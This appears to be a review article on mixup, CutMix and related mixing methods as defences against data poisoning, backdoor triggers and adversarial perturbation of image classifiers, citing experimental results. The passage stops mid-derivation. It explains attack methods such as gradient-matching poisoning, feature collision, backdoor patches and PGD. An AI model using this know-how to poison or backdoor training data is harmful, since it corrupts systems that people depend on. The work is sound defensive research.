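# Mixup and related image-mixing methods as a defence against data poisoning and adversarial perturbation

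## Poisoned training data, adversarial images and how mixup works

Mixup is a method of training image classifiers on blends of images. For example, the network might receive a weighted average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph, and it is trained to predict "cat" and "dog" in the same proportions. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to make classifiers more accurate. Researchers later proposed mixup and related methods, such as CutMix (which pastes a rectangle of one image onto another), as defences that need little extra computation against two kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the images used to train the classifier. In adversarial perturbation, the attacker makes a small malicious change to an image given to the trained classifier.

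### What ordinary training leaves open

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. To train it one needs n images with labels. A label y is a list with one entry per class: a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. Practitioners call this a one-hot label. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, every cat has the label (1, 0, 0). A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how far the output lies from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a one-hot label is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Standard training looks for the network weights that make the average loss as small as possible:

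R(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is called empirical risk minimisation. The sum depends on the value of f only at the n training points, so two networks that agree on the training images get the same score, however differently they behave on the images in between. This might not matter much for a small model, which has little freedom to behave oddly, but modern networks have far more. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network with a million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. A network of that size can memorise its training set, and they connect this with the sudden changes of prediction that occur just outside it.

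### Attacks on the training data

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker may add a perturbation Δᵢ to a small number of the N training images. The victim then trains as usual and ends up with weights θ(Δ) that depend on what the attacker did. The attacker wants the perturbations for which those weights give chosen test images x_t a wrong label y_adv:

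minimise over Δ: Σ_t ℓ(f(x_t; θ(Δ)), y_adv)

where θ(Δ) minimises (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + Δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Nobody solves this exactly for a deep network, since every candidate Δ would call for a fresh round of training. Practical attacks take shortcuts.

A **backdoor** attack uses a fixed rule instead of optimisation. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images labelled as the target class, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. The attacker later adds the same trigger to a test image from another class. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The attacker is limited by the size of the trigger and the number of images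 that carry it. Borgnia and colleagues, for example, used 4 × 4 pixel patches on either all or a tenth of the training images in one class. The attack's success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Accuracy on clean images usually stays high, so routine testing does not reveal the backdoor.

**Targeted poisoning** needs no trigger and no access to the test image. The attacker chooses a particular image and the wrong class it should receive, then perturbs a few training images to cause that error. Most such attacks are clean-label, meaning that the altered images still look correctly labelled to a person. In the experiments of Borgnia and colleagues, the attacker could alter 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and change each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its full range. The attack, Witches' Brew, shapes the perturbations so that the gradient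 of the victim's ordinary training loss lines up with the gradient that would push the target image into the wrong class. Reducing the training loss then also pushes the target towards that class. The attack on a single target either succeeds or fails, so experimenters repeat it with new targets and newly trained networks and report the success rate. Borgnia and colleagues averaged over 20 runs, so the result of one run changes the rate by five percentage points, and small differences between defences are weak evidence that one is better.

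With **unlearnable examples** the roles look different, because the person who perturbs the data may be protecting it. Someone who posts photographs online may want them to be useless for training. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, assume that this person controls only their own images, cannot interfere with training and cannot change anything after publication. The perturbation stays within 8/255 per pixel. It solves a minimisation inside a minimisation: for a source network f′ with weights θ,

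minimise over θ: the average of [ minimise over δ: ℓ(f′(x + δ), y) ], with δ inside the limit

The noise drives the training loss towards zero before the network has learned anything about cats or trucks, and an example with almost no loss barely changes the weights. The attack succeeds if the network's accuracy on clean test images is low. When the noise was added to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, fell from 94.77% to 19.93%, where guessing would give 10%. This fits Vassilev and colleagues' definition of availability poisoning, which degrades the model as a whole instead of planting one particular error.

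### Attacks on the test image

An attacker who acts after training controls only the model's input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. If the model correctly classifies an image x as class c, an adversarial example is any valid image z within distance ε of x that the model assigns to a different class. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can change every value in the image, but each by at most eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

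The simplest way to look for such a z is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

The gradient tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, once. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes it as built for speed, not for finding the best perturbation; that 2016 paper adds that many smaller steps do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those smaller steps, each of size η, and after each one pulls the image back inside the permitted region:

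x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

where Π is the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. A weak attack makes this number too high. This can happen through gradient masking, where the defence spoils the gradients that the attack needs without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein showed this with a published model so confident in its answers that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero at nearly every pixel. The model looked robust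 because PGD had no useful gradient to follow. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, restored the gradients, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one of which uses a loss that rescaling doesn't affect. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model and needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommend it as a minimum test.

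AutoAttack is only a minimum test because it is the same for every defence. An attacker who knows about the defence can use an adaptive attack, which takes it into account, while an oblivious attack ignores it. Against mixup, an oblivious poisoner would prepare the perturbations on a normally trained network, and an adaptive one would prepare them on a network trained with mixup, as Borgnia and colleagues did. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long record of defences that passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones. In one study they cite, adaptive attacks got around 13 published defences.

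Adversarial training has survived such scrutiny better than most. It generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network their correct labels. In the form given by Mądry and colleagues, it minimises the worst loss inside the permitted region:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximise over δ: ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest PGD attack. Adversarial training requires several extra gradient calculations per image, though, and usually reduces accuracy on clean images. A defence based on simple averages would require much less computation.

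### Mixing images and labels

The mixup procedure fits in a few lines of code. For each step of training:

1. Take a batch of training images with their one-hot labels.
2. Shuffle a copy of the batch, so that each image gets a random partner.
3. Draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution.
4. Replace each pair by the blend x̃ = λ·x₁ + (1−λ)·x₂ with the label ỹ = λ·y₁ + (1−λ)·y₂.
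5. Compute the loss on the blends and update the weights as usual.

When the finished classifier goes to work, it receives ordinary unmixed images.

Suppose an image has four grey pixels. A cat picture has the values (200, 40, 120, 80) and the label (1, 0, 0); a dog picture has (100, 140, 20, 180) and (0, 1, 0). With λ = 0.7, the first pixel of the blend is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the whole blend is (170, 70, 90, 110) with the label (0.7, 0.3, 0). The cross-entropy loss is −0.7·log p(cat) − 0.3·log p(dog). A network that assigns 99% to cat and 1% to dog has a loss of about 1.39. The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the network assigns 70% to cat and 30% to dog. Mixup therefore penalises overconfidence between training images, which standard training does not do.

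The parameter α controls how evenly the images are mixed. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. As α approaches 0, λ tends to fall closer to 0 or 1, so each blend is nearly identical to one of the original images and training is close to standard training. Large values of α push λ towards one half. This matters for defence because a small α mixes images less than one might expect. At α = 0.2, a value that Zhang and colleagues used on the ImageNet dataset, about two in three blends take at least nine tenths of their content from a single image, compared with one in five at α = 1.

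Mixup can also combine more than two images. For a mixture width of k, one draws weights λ₁, …, λ_k that sum to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two weights, and forms x̃ = Σⱼ λⱼ·xⱼ and ỹ = Σⱼ λⱼ·yⱼ. Zhang and colleagues tried three or more images in preliminary experiments, but they saw no further gain in accuracy and needed more computation, so they settled on pairs. Borgnia and colleagues later returned to wider mixtures as a defence.

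Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, thought blended images looked unnatural and confused the network about where an object was. Their method cuts and pastes:

x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂,  ỹ = λ·y₁ + (1−λ)·y₂

Here M is a mask with 0 inside a randomly placed rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The rectangle's sides are √(1−λ) times the image's width and height, so it covers a fraction 1−λ of the image, which is also the second image's weight in the label. With λ = 0.75, the sides are half as long as the image's. If the four pixels in the example are arranged as a square, the rectangle replaces one pixel. If that is the last one, the cat picture becomes (200, 40, 120, 180) with the label (0.75, 0.25, 0).

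Both methods are cases of an older idea, vicinal risk minimisation, which Zhang and colleagues take from work by Chapelle and colleagues in 2000. Instead of measuring the loss only at the training points, one defines a neighbourhood (a "vicinity") around each of them, draws m new examples from those neighbourhoods, and minimises the average loss there:

R_ν(f) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ)

One such neighbourhood consists of copies of an image with random noise added and the label kept, and another consists of flipped or slightly rotated copies. Both assume that nearby images share a class, and someone has to know which changes leave the class the same. Mixup's neighbourhood extends from each image towards every other image, including those of other classes, and requires no knowledge of what the images show. The gains seem to come from mixing different classes, since blending only images of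 the same class did not produce them.

### From accuracy trick to standard recipe

Mixup became popular because it improved accuracy on standard image benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used it to cut the test error of a PreAct ResNet-18 network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, mixup lowered ResNet-50's error only from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 passes through the data, but after 200 passes the error was 22.1% with mixup and 23.6% with standard training. They also reported that mixup reduced memorisation of random wrong labels and improved resistance to adversarial images. Two years later, Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 300 passes and measured errors of 23.68% without mixing, 22.58% with mixup and 21.40% with CutMix.

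Research training recipes in 2026 still routinely include both mixup and CutMix. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) applies one of the two to every batch, chosen at random with equal probability, with α = 0.8 for mixup and α = 1 for CutMix, and describes this as established practice. *Masked Swingers* (2026) uses the same procedure and values to fine-tune a network pretrained without labels. The values also appear in *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) and *SF-Mamba* (2026), which concern quite different architectures. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, list eight training recipes from timm, a public library of image models. All eight use mixup and seven use CutMix. Many public models therefore already have whatever protection mixing gives, as a side effect of standard training, though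 these papers don't show how commercial classifiers are trained.

Mixing images does not always improve accuracy more than altering single images does. Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026), in *TreemapMix*, compared training methods on ImageNet with four sizes of vision transformer. On the smallest, mixup and CutMix together reached 76.20% accuracy, below the 77.94% from altering single images. On the largest, mixing did better, with 81.09% against 80.28%. Zhang and colleagues had found in 2017 that larger networks and longer training gain most from mixup. The earlier verdict on mixing more than two images may also need revising, since mosaics of six images gave the best accuracy at every model size, although the mosaics tiled the images instead of blending them and were trained with a different loss function.

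### Dilution and smoothness

One hope is that mixing images will stop an attacker by diluting the poison. If a poisoner has raised a pixel by 8 steps and the poisoned image makes up 0.7 of a blend, the pixel rises by only 5.6 steps in the blend; at a share of 0.3 it rises by 2.4. The rest of the blend comes from another image, which is nearly always clean when the attacker controls 1% of the data. Mixing more images dilutes the poison further. With four images and α = 1, the poisoned one contributes a quarter on average and more than half only one time in eight. CutMix either keeps each pixel of the perturbation at full strength or removes it, which may break up a pattern that has to appear whole. But mixup scales down the attacker's label by the same factor as the perturbation, so a network could still learn to associate a faint trigger with a small share of the target class. Dilution during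 training also doesn't weaken an adversarial example, because the network receives it after training, without any mixing.

Mixing may also help by making the model smoother, which could defend against both poisoning and adversarial images. Borgnia and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as gerrymandering: the network draws an erratic boundary that puts one image in the wrong class while nearby images stay in the right one. Mixup trains the network to change its output gradually between images, which makes such an isolated region harder to maintain. At test time, a flatter function should give smaller gradients, which are less useful to an attacker who follows them. Zhang and colleagues found smaller gradients in a CIFAR-10 network trained with mixup, at points on the lines between training images.

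However, an attacker doesn't have to move along those lines, and even a linear function can be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear model. If an image has n values and the weights have average size m, changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255 and m = 0.1, each value contributes about 0.003 to the shift, and together they move the output by more than 9. Training on a neighbourhood of each image doesn't solve the problem if it misses the directions an attacker would choose. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise as large as the attacker's perturbation. FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% and 90.4% of images in two variants, compared with 89.4% with no defence. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Mixup moves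 images towards other real images, which is a better-informed choice than random noise, but these directions are also chosen without regard to which changes would harm the model most.

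## Mixing against backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger is one fixed pattern, which makes it easy to follow through mixup and CutMix. Suppose the attacker's target class is "truck" and some truck photographs in the training set carry a small white patch. Write t for the change that the patch makes to an image. When mixup blends a patched truck x₁ + t with a clean image x₂, the result is

λ·(x₁ + t) + (1−λ)·x₂ = [λ·x₁ + (1−λ)·x₂] + λ·t

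The bracketed term is the blend that a clean truck image would have produced, and the patch is overlaid on it at opacity λ. The label also gives "truck" a weight of λ, so a network can fit all such examples by increasing its output for "truck" in proportion to the patch's opacity. At test time the attacker shows the patch at full opacity, and this rule gives "truck" its full weight.

CutMix breaks this proportion. A patched truck may supply either the background or the pasted rectangle, and in both cases the patch can remain whole, be partly cut off or disappear. One mixture might show the complete patch with only 0.3 of the label on "truck", while another has 0.7 on "truck" and no patch. For a rough estimate, we can treat the patch as a single point, ignore the edges of the image, and take the truck's share s of the mixture to be uniform between 0 and 1, as it is at α = 1. The point survives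 with probability s, so it disappears from half of the mixtures that combine a patched truck with another class. The average label weight on "truck" is ∫s² ds / ∫s ds = 2/3 when the point survives and still 1/3 when it doesn't. A network that relied only on the patch would get the patch-free mixtures wrong, so it has to learn features of the trucks themselves to do better.

### The dilution arithmetic

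Mixing also changes how often the network trains on poisoned images. If a fraction p of the training images is poisoned, a mixture of k random images contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. With equal weights, each poisoned image contributes 1/k of the mixture. At p = 1%, 100 of 10,000 training examples carry the poison at full strength without mixing, about 199 carry it at half strength with k = 2, and about 394 carry it at quarter strength with k = 4. The expected total amount of poison is the same each time, so a defender who relies on dilution assumes that a network learns less from many faint triggers than from a few strong ones.

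The supply of clean images in the target class probably matters more than the strength of the trigger. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If a tenth of the trucks carry the patch (500 images, or 1% of the dataset), the network has to recognise the other 4,500 by their shape, and the features it learns from them also work for the patched ones. If all 5,000 carry it, the opacities of the patches in every mixup blend add up exactly to the weight of "truck" in the label, even when both images are patched trucks. The patch is then a perfect predictor and much simpler than a truck, and no choice of λ or k changes that. CutMix still produces pieces of truck without a patch, because it cuts up the images and some of the pieces don't include the patch.

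### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Borgnia and colleagues tested both methods in 2020, and *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) extended the work. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 4 × 4 patches added to correctly labelled images of one target class, then tested it on patched images from one other class. The 2020 figures average four runs and the 2021 figures average twenty, with different pairs of classes.

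| Poison success rate | 10% of class patched, 2020 | 10% of class patched, 2021 | Whole class patched, 2020 | Whole class patched, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57% | 45.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 42% | 23.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| CutMix | 23% | 7.0% | 36% | 14.1% |

The results fit the arithmetic. Mixup helps when most of the target class is clean and does nothing when every image carries the patch, while CutMix helps in both cases. Accuracy on clean images supports the same explanation. With the whole class patched, the undefended network in the 2021 experiments scored 85.0%, almost ten points below normal. One test image in ten belongs to the target class, so a network that cannot recognise that class without the patch would lose about this much accuracy. Mixup left accuracy at 85.3%, but CutMix restored it to 94.2%, so the network trained with CutMix had learned to recognise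 the class without the patch.

The two studies report quite different numbers, most visibly for CutMix (36% against 14.1%). Chance probably accounts for much of this gap, because a single failure in four runs moves the average a long way. Three runs at 14% and one at 100%, for example, would average 35.5%. The undefended rate at 10% poisoning, which involves no mixing, also differs by eleven points between the studies. The mixing weights may have contributed too. The 2020 study drew them at random, so some blends showed the patch at almost full strength, whereas the 2021 paper describes equal weights, under which a patch in a two-image blend never exceeds half strength. Both studies rank the methods in the same order, and this ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The twenty-run figures are the better estimate of the size of the effect.

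In 2021 Borgnia and colleagues added two subtler attacks. The hidden-trigger backdoor perturbs images of the target class until the network's internal features for them resemble those of patched images from another class, so the patch itself never appears in the training set. The clean-label backdoor uses a visible patch, but first makes the target images harder to recognise so that the network relies on the patch. Mixup cut the success rate of the hidden-trigger attack from 60% to 20%, and CutMix cut it to 10%. For the clean-label attack, mixup cut the rate from 65% to 25%, and CutMix cut it to 15%. These are averages of 20 trials, so the gap between mixup and CutMix is about two trials in each case.

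Both attacks are fragile even without a defence. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which introduced a stronger hidden-trigger attack, reports that the older hidden-trigger and clean-label methods succeeded on average only 4.1% and 3.7% of the time when the victim trained a network from scratch and the attacker could change 1% of the images by at most 16/255. The baselines of 60% and 65% therefore depend heavily on the test conditions, and stopping these attacks is weak evidence that a defence would stop stronger ones.

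### Comparison with filtering

As an alternative to mixing, most of these experiments also test two filters that try to find and remove the poisoned images. Both first train a network on the suspect data and then examine the features it computes for each image. Spectral signatures finds the direction along which those features vary most (the top singular vector of their covariance matrix), scores each image by how strongly its features align with that direction, and removes the highest scorers. Activation clustering groups the features with k-means, assuming that poisoned images form their own cluster. The defender then retrains on the remaining images. Neither filter can help when every image in a class carries the patch, since removing the poisoned images would leave none of that class.

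In the 2021 experiments, the filters barely changed the attack's success rate when a tenth of the class was patched. The rate was 48.3% with spectral signatures and 44.0% with activation clustering, against 45.6% with no defence. Clean accuracy fell to 92.3% and 89.4% respectively, compared with 95.1% for CutMix. The filters did little better against the two subtler attacks, at best reducing the success rate from 65% to 45%.

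Other papers report conflicting results for the filters. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that activation clustering found none of the images poisoned with a standard patch and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the clean ones, while spectral signatures found 28% of the poisoned images. When the attack instead sent each class to a different wrong class, activation clustering caught 79% and spectral signatures caught none. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), by contrast, spectral signatures cut a patch attack's success rate from 82.8% to 0.6%, and activation clustering cut it to 0.4%. The filters did worse when the attacker used the network's confidence to choose which images to poison, but activation clustering still held the success rate to 10.1%. Because the results vary so much, Borgnia and colleagues' finding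 that CutMix beats filtering may not hold far beyond the setup they tested.

### Wrong labels and larger triggers

Later work supports the CutMix result for small patches on correctly labelled images. For most other backdoors the support is weak or missing.

The most direct rerun is by Gao (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack Via Prerequisite Transformation*. It is a single-author preprint whose undefended networks reached only about 80% accuracy, so the exact figures deserve caution. In each of two experiments, Gao patched 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 5% of the training set. In the first, all of them belonged to the target class, "bird". Mixup lowered the attack's success rate from 81.6% to 67.0%, and CutMix lowered it to 41.6%. In the second, Gao patched 250 images from each of the ten classes and labelled them all as birds. The success rate fell from 95.7% to only 90.6% with mixup and 83.9%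 with CutMix. In this second experiment, Gao saw high accuracy together with a low success rate only in the first few passes through the data, before the network had learned the trigger.

The false labels probably explain the difference. A network can learn something about birds from a patch-free piece of a real bird, but it can learn nothing useful from a patch-free piece of a cat labelled "bird". Thousands of other cats are labelled correctly, so the patch remains the only feature that predicts the wrong label. Borgnia and colleagues left the labels unchanged in their patch experiments, so they tested the kind of attack that CutMix handles best. Many standard backdoor attacks do change the labels.

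Triggers that cover the whole image raise a different problem. A blended trigger overlays a faint pattern on every pixel, a warped trigger bends the whole picture slightly, and a dynamic trigger differs from image to image. Any rectangle that CutMix takes from an image with a blended or warped trigger is likely to contain part of the trigger, so the clean pieces the method depends on become rare.

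Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, compared mixing methods on several of these triggers as part of a larger defence. They first train a network only to identify suspect images. It learns the triggers faster than the real classes, so they set aside the images it classifies with unusually high confidence. They then train a second network on mixtures of the remaining images, and in a last stage add the suspect images with new labels. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and tried four mixing methods in this framework, including their own, AttentionMix, which takes the region to which a network responds most strongly and blends it with the same region of another image. In a poisoned network, this region is often the trigger.

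| Trigger | No defence | Framework with mixup | Framework with CutMix | Framework with AttentionMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false labels | 100% | 0.27% | 0.40% | 0.62% |
| Blended | 99.76% | 3.49% | 1.07% | 0.63% |
| Dynamic | 95.18% | 42.10% | 53.23% | 1.13% |
| Patch, correct labels | 96.93% | 20.03% | 1.16% | 1.01% |

Zhu and colleagues also list a warped trigger, but its success rates and accuracies for both mixup and CutMix are identical to those in the dynamic column. One of the two columns is probably a copying error, so the 42% and 53% could belong to either trigger. Either way, both methods failed on at least one trigger that AttentionMix stopped.

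Much of the reduction in attack success for patch triggers came from the filter. Filtering alone lowered the success rate to 10.0% for the patch with false labels and 2.7% for the correctly labelled patch. Mixing did more against the blended trigger, which succeeded 76.7% of the time after filtering and 1.4% after AttentionMix was added. It did less against the dynamic trigger, which still succeeded half the time until Zhu and colleagues added the last stage. They ran this breakdown with AttentionMix, so the contribution of CutMix by itself is unknown.

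*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tested mixup more widely, without such a filter, as a way to repair networks that already contained a backdoor. Mixup lowered the average success of six attacks from 99.0% to 69.7% and reduced accuracy by more than five points. The results varied widely between attacks. Success fell from 95.2% to 8.8% for a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass and from 99.9% to 52.1% for a wave-like pattern, but stayed at 99.1% for a blended noise pattern and 93.8% for a patch on correctly labelled images. The paper's explanation is that an augmentation works when it resembles the trigger. This fits the reflection, which is a kind of overlay, but the blended pattern is also an overlay and mixup had little effect on it. The reflection attack also used a different dataset, of traffic signs. The paper's own repair method lowered the average to 7.2%.

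### Triggers designed by optimisation

The attacks described so far use a pattern that the attacker picks in advance. A stronger attacker can use a stand-in network to compute the trigger or the changes to the training images. *Sleeper Agent* uses gradient matching, the technique behind Witches' Brew, to compute small perturbations for 1% of the training images. Ordinary training on these images makes the network respond to a trigger patch that appears in none of them. Mixup lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 85.3% to 69.8%, give or take about eleven points on the second figure. Spectral signatures reduced it to 37.2%. Activation clustering reduced it to 15.2% but also lowered clean accuracy from about 92% to 72%. Both filters beat mixup here, the reverse of the 2021 comparison. *Sleeper Agent* does not test CutMix, which could help only by breaking up the perturbations,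 since the training images contain no patch.

In *Silent Killer*, Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) optimised the trigger as well. They computed a single faint pattern, at most 16/255 per pixel, that pushes images of one class towards another on a cleanly trained network. They then used gradient matching to make the victim's network respond to it more reliably. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 90.7% of the time on an undefended ResNet-18 and 94.2% of the time with mixup. Activation clustering reduced the rate to 71.3% but again damaged accuracy. They did not test CutMix either. Dilution is less effective against such a trigger because the pattern is already an adversarial perturbation, so part of its effect needs no poisoned data.

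None of these experiments tests CutMix against a backdoor attacker who has planned for it. The nearest recent case is *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), which studies a victim who enlarges the training set with images from a generative model. This augmentation weakened most existing clean-label attacks, much as mixing does. An attack designed for it had nearly perfect success on two of three datasets and 39.9% success on the third, which has 196 classes of car. By analogy, the fall to 7.0% under CutMix might not last against an attacker who expected it, and an image-wide trigger would be a natural choice for that attacker.

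Attackers can even install a backdoor through the augmentation code. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes such an attack on AugMix, a method that blends several altered versions of one image. The attacker controls the supposedly random settings of the augmentation so that training on clean data installs the backdoor. The trigger worked 95.8% of the time on a ResNet-50. Unmodified AugMix could have produced each of the altered images, which makes the tampering hard to detect.

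### Mixing as one part of a defence

CutMix is still among the standard defences. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a software toolbox for backdoor research, includes it as one of ten defences and classes it as "poison suppression", meaning that it acts during training without identifying the poisoned images. However, researchers now more often combine mixing with a method for finding suspect images.

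*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) presents a defence that first trains the network's feature layers without labels, so that false labels cannot tie a trigger to a class. It then keeps the half of the labels that look most credible and finishes training with MixMatch, a method for partly labelled data that includes mixup. On a set of face photographs, it cut the success rates of patch, blended and warped attacks from 88–99% to below 0.2%. When Zhu and colleagues retested it on CIFAR-10, one version of the correctly labelled patch attack still succeeded 91.1% of the time. That attack puts no false labels in the data, so looking for doubtful labels is of little use against it.

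*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) makes use of mixup's main weakness, which is that triggers always survive the blending. It addresses semi-supervised learning, where the defender has a small set of trusted labelled images and a large unlabelled set that may contain poison. In the second stage of training, the defence blends unlabelled images on which the network is confident with labelled images from all classes. The trigger then appears alongside many classes, so it is no longer linked only to the attacker's target. It is hard to tell how much this adds, because the filtering and obstruction steps had already cut the success rate of existing attacks from 90% to 1%.

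The evidence for cut-and-paste mixing is more direct in self-supervised learning, where a network learns features without labels. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reports tests of i-CutMix, a CutMix variant for unlabelled images, with 0.5% and 1% of the data poisoned. Used alone, i-CutMix kept the attack's success rate low and gave better accuracy than PatchSearch, a filter that searches for trigger patches. Adding i-CutMix to either of two filters improved their results. These findings extend the CutMix result to self-supervised training, but still only for triggers that a cut can break.

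By 2026, some of the main comparisons no longer included plain CutMix. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compares nine other defences on vision transformers trained on the full ImageNet dataset. In that comparison, the framework of Zhu and colleagues, which includes AttentionMix, cut a patch attack's success rate from 100% to 0.13%, so combining filtering with mixing also works on larger images and newer networks. Defences without mixing now cover a wide range of triggers too. TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), reduced the average success rate of the CIFAR-10 attacks it was tested on from 97.9% to 3.8%, but clean accuracy under the defence was 85.8%. CutMix stops fewer kinds of trigger, but it raised clean accuracy in the 2021 patch experiments, so it is easy to add to a defence that uses another method for detection.

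## Mixing against targeted poisoning

CutMix weakens a backdoor by cutting up the trigger, but targeted poisoning doesn't use a trigger. To get one photograph of an otter classified as a dog, for example, the attacker adds faint noise to some of the dog photographs in the training set. The attacker uses their own network to compute different noise for each photograph, hoping that the victim's network will respond to it in the same way. Training with mixup therefore changes both the strength of the poison and the network whose behaviour the attacker has to predict.

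### From colliding features to matching gradients

Many people who need a classifier take a pretrained network, freeze every layer except the last, and train only that layer on their own images. The frozen layers turn an image x into a list of features g(x), and the last layer draws flat boundaries between the classes in the space of those features. Poison Frogs, an attack from 2018, exploits this arrangement through feature collision. It starts from an image x_b of the class the attacker wants and looks for a small change δ that gives this image nearly the same features as the target x_t:

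minimise over δ: ‖g(x_b + δ) − g(x_t)‖² + β·‖δ‖²

The second term, weighted by β, keeps the change to the image small. The poisoned image still looks like a dog and has the label "dog", but the last layer receives nearly the same features for it as for the otter. Training the layer to classify the poison as a dog therefore makes it classify the otter as a dog too.

Convex Polytope surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space. The attacker arranges their features so that g(x_t) = Σⱼ cⱼ·g(xⱼ + δⱼ), where the weights cⱼ are positive and sum to 1. Because the last layer is linear, the "dog" score minus the "otter" score at the target is the same weighted average of that difference at the poisons. If every poison is classified as a dog, the "dog" score must therefore also be higher than the "otter" score at the target. A later version, Bullseye Polytope, puts the target near the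 centre of the poisons, so that they still surround it if the features shift a little.

Both attacks rely on the network's features staying as the attacker found them, but training the whole network from scratch produces different features. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tested the Poison Frogs and Bullseye objectives against ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The two attacks succeeded 1.25% and 3.75% of the time, compared with 90% for the paper's own method, gradient matching.

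Gradient matching is a shortcut for the two-level problem that avoids simulating the victim's training. The attacker takes one cleanly trained network with fixed weights θ and looks for the perturbations Δ that minimise

B(Δ) = 1 − cos( ∇θ ℓ(f(x_t; θ), y_adv), Σᵢ ∇θ ℓ(f(xᵢ + Δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) )

The sum runs over the poisoned images, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way. Geiping and colleagues proved that each sufficiently small training step then also lowers the loss for the wrong label, provided the gradients stay aligned throughout training. The attack produces alignment only at the θ it started from, but in experiments the alignment carried over to freshly initialised networks.

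The poisons worked every time when the victim trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim used ordinary random crops and flips. When the attackers also applied random crops and flips while computing the poisons, the success rate rose to 91.25%. A mild change in training can therefore look like a strong defence if it is tested only against attacks that don't account for it.

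### Does linear behaviour remove the pocket?

Borgnia and colleagues' case for mixup rests on the gerrymandering picture, in which the network bends its boundary around one image. Suppose that the otter lies on the line between two clean training images a and b, neither of them a dog, so that x_t = μ·a + (1−μ)·b. Mixup trains the network towards

p_dog(x_t) = μ·p_dog(a) + (1−μ)·p_dog(b)

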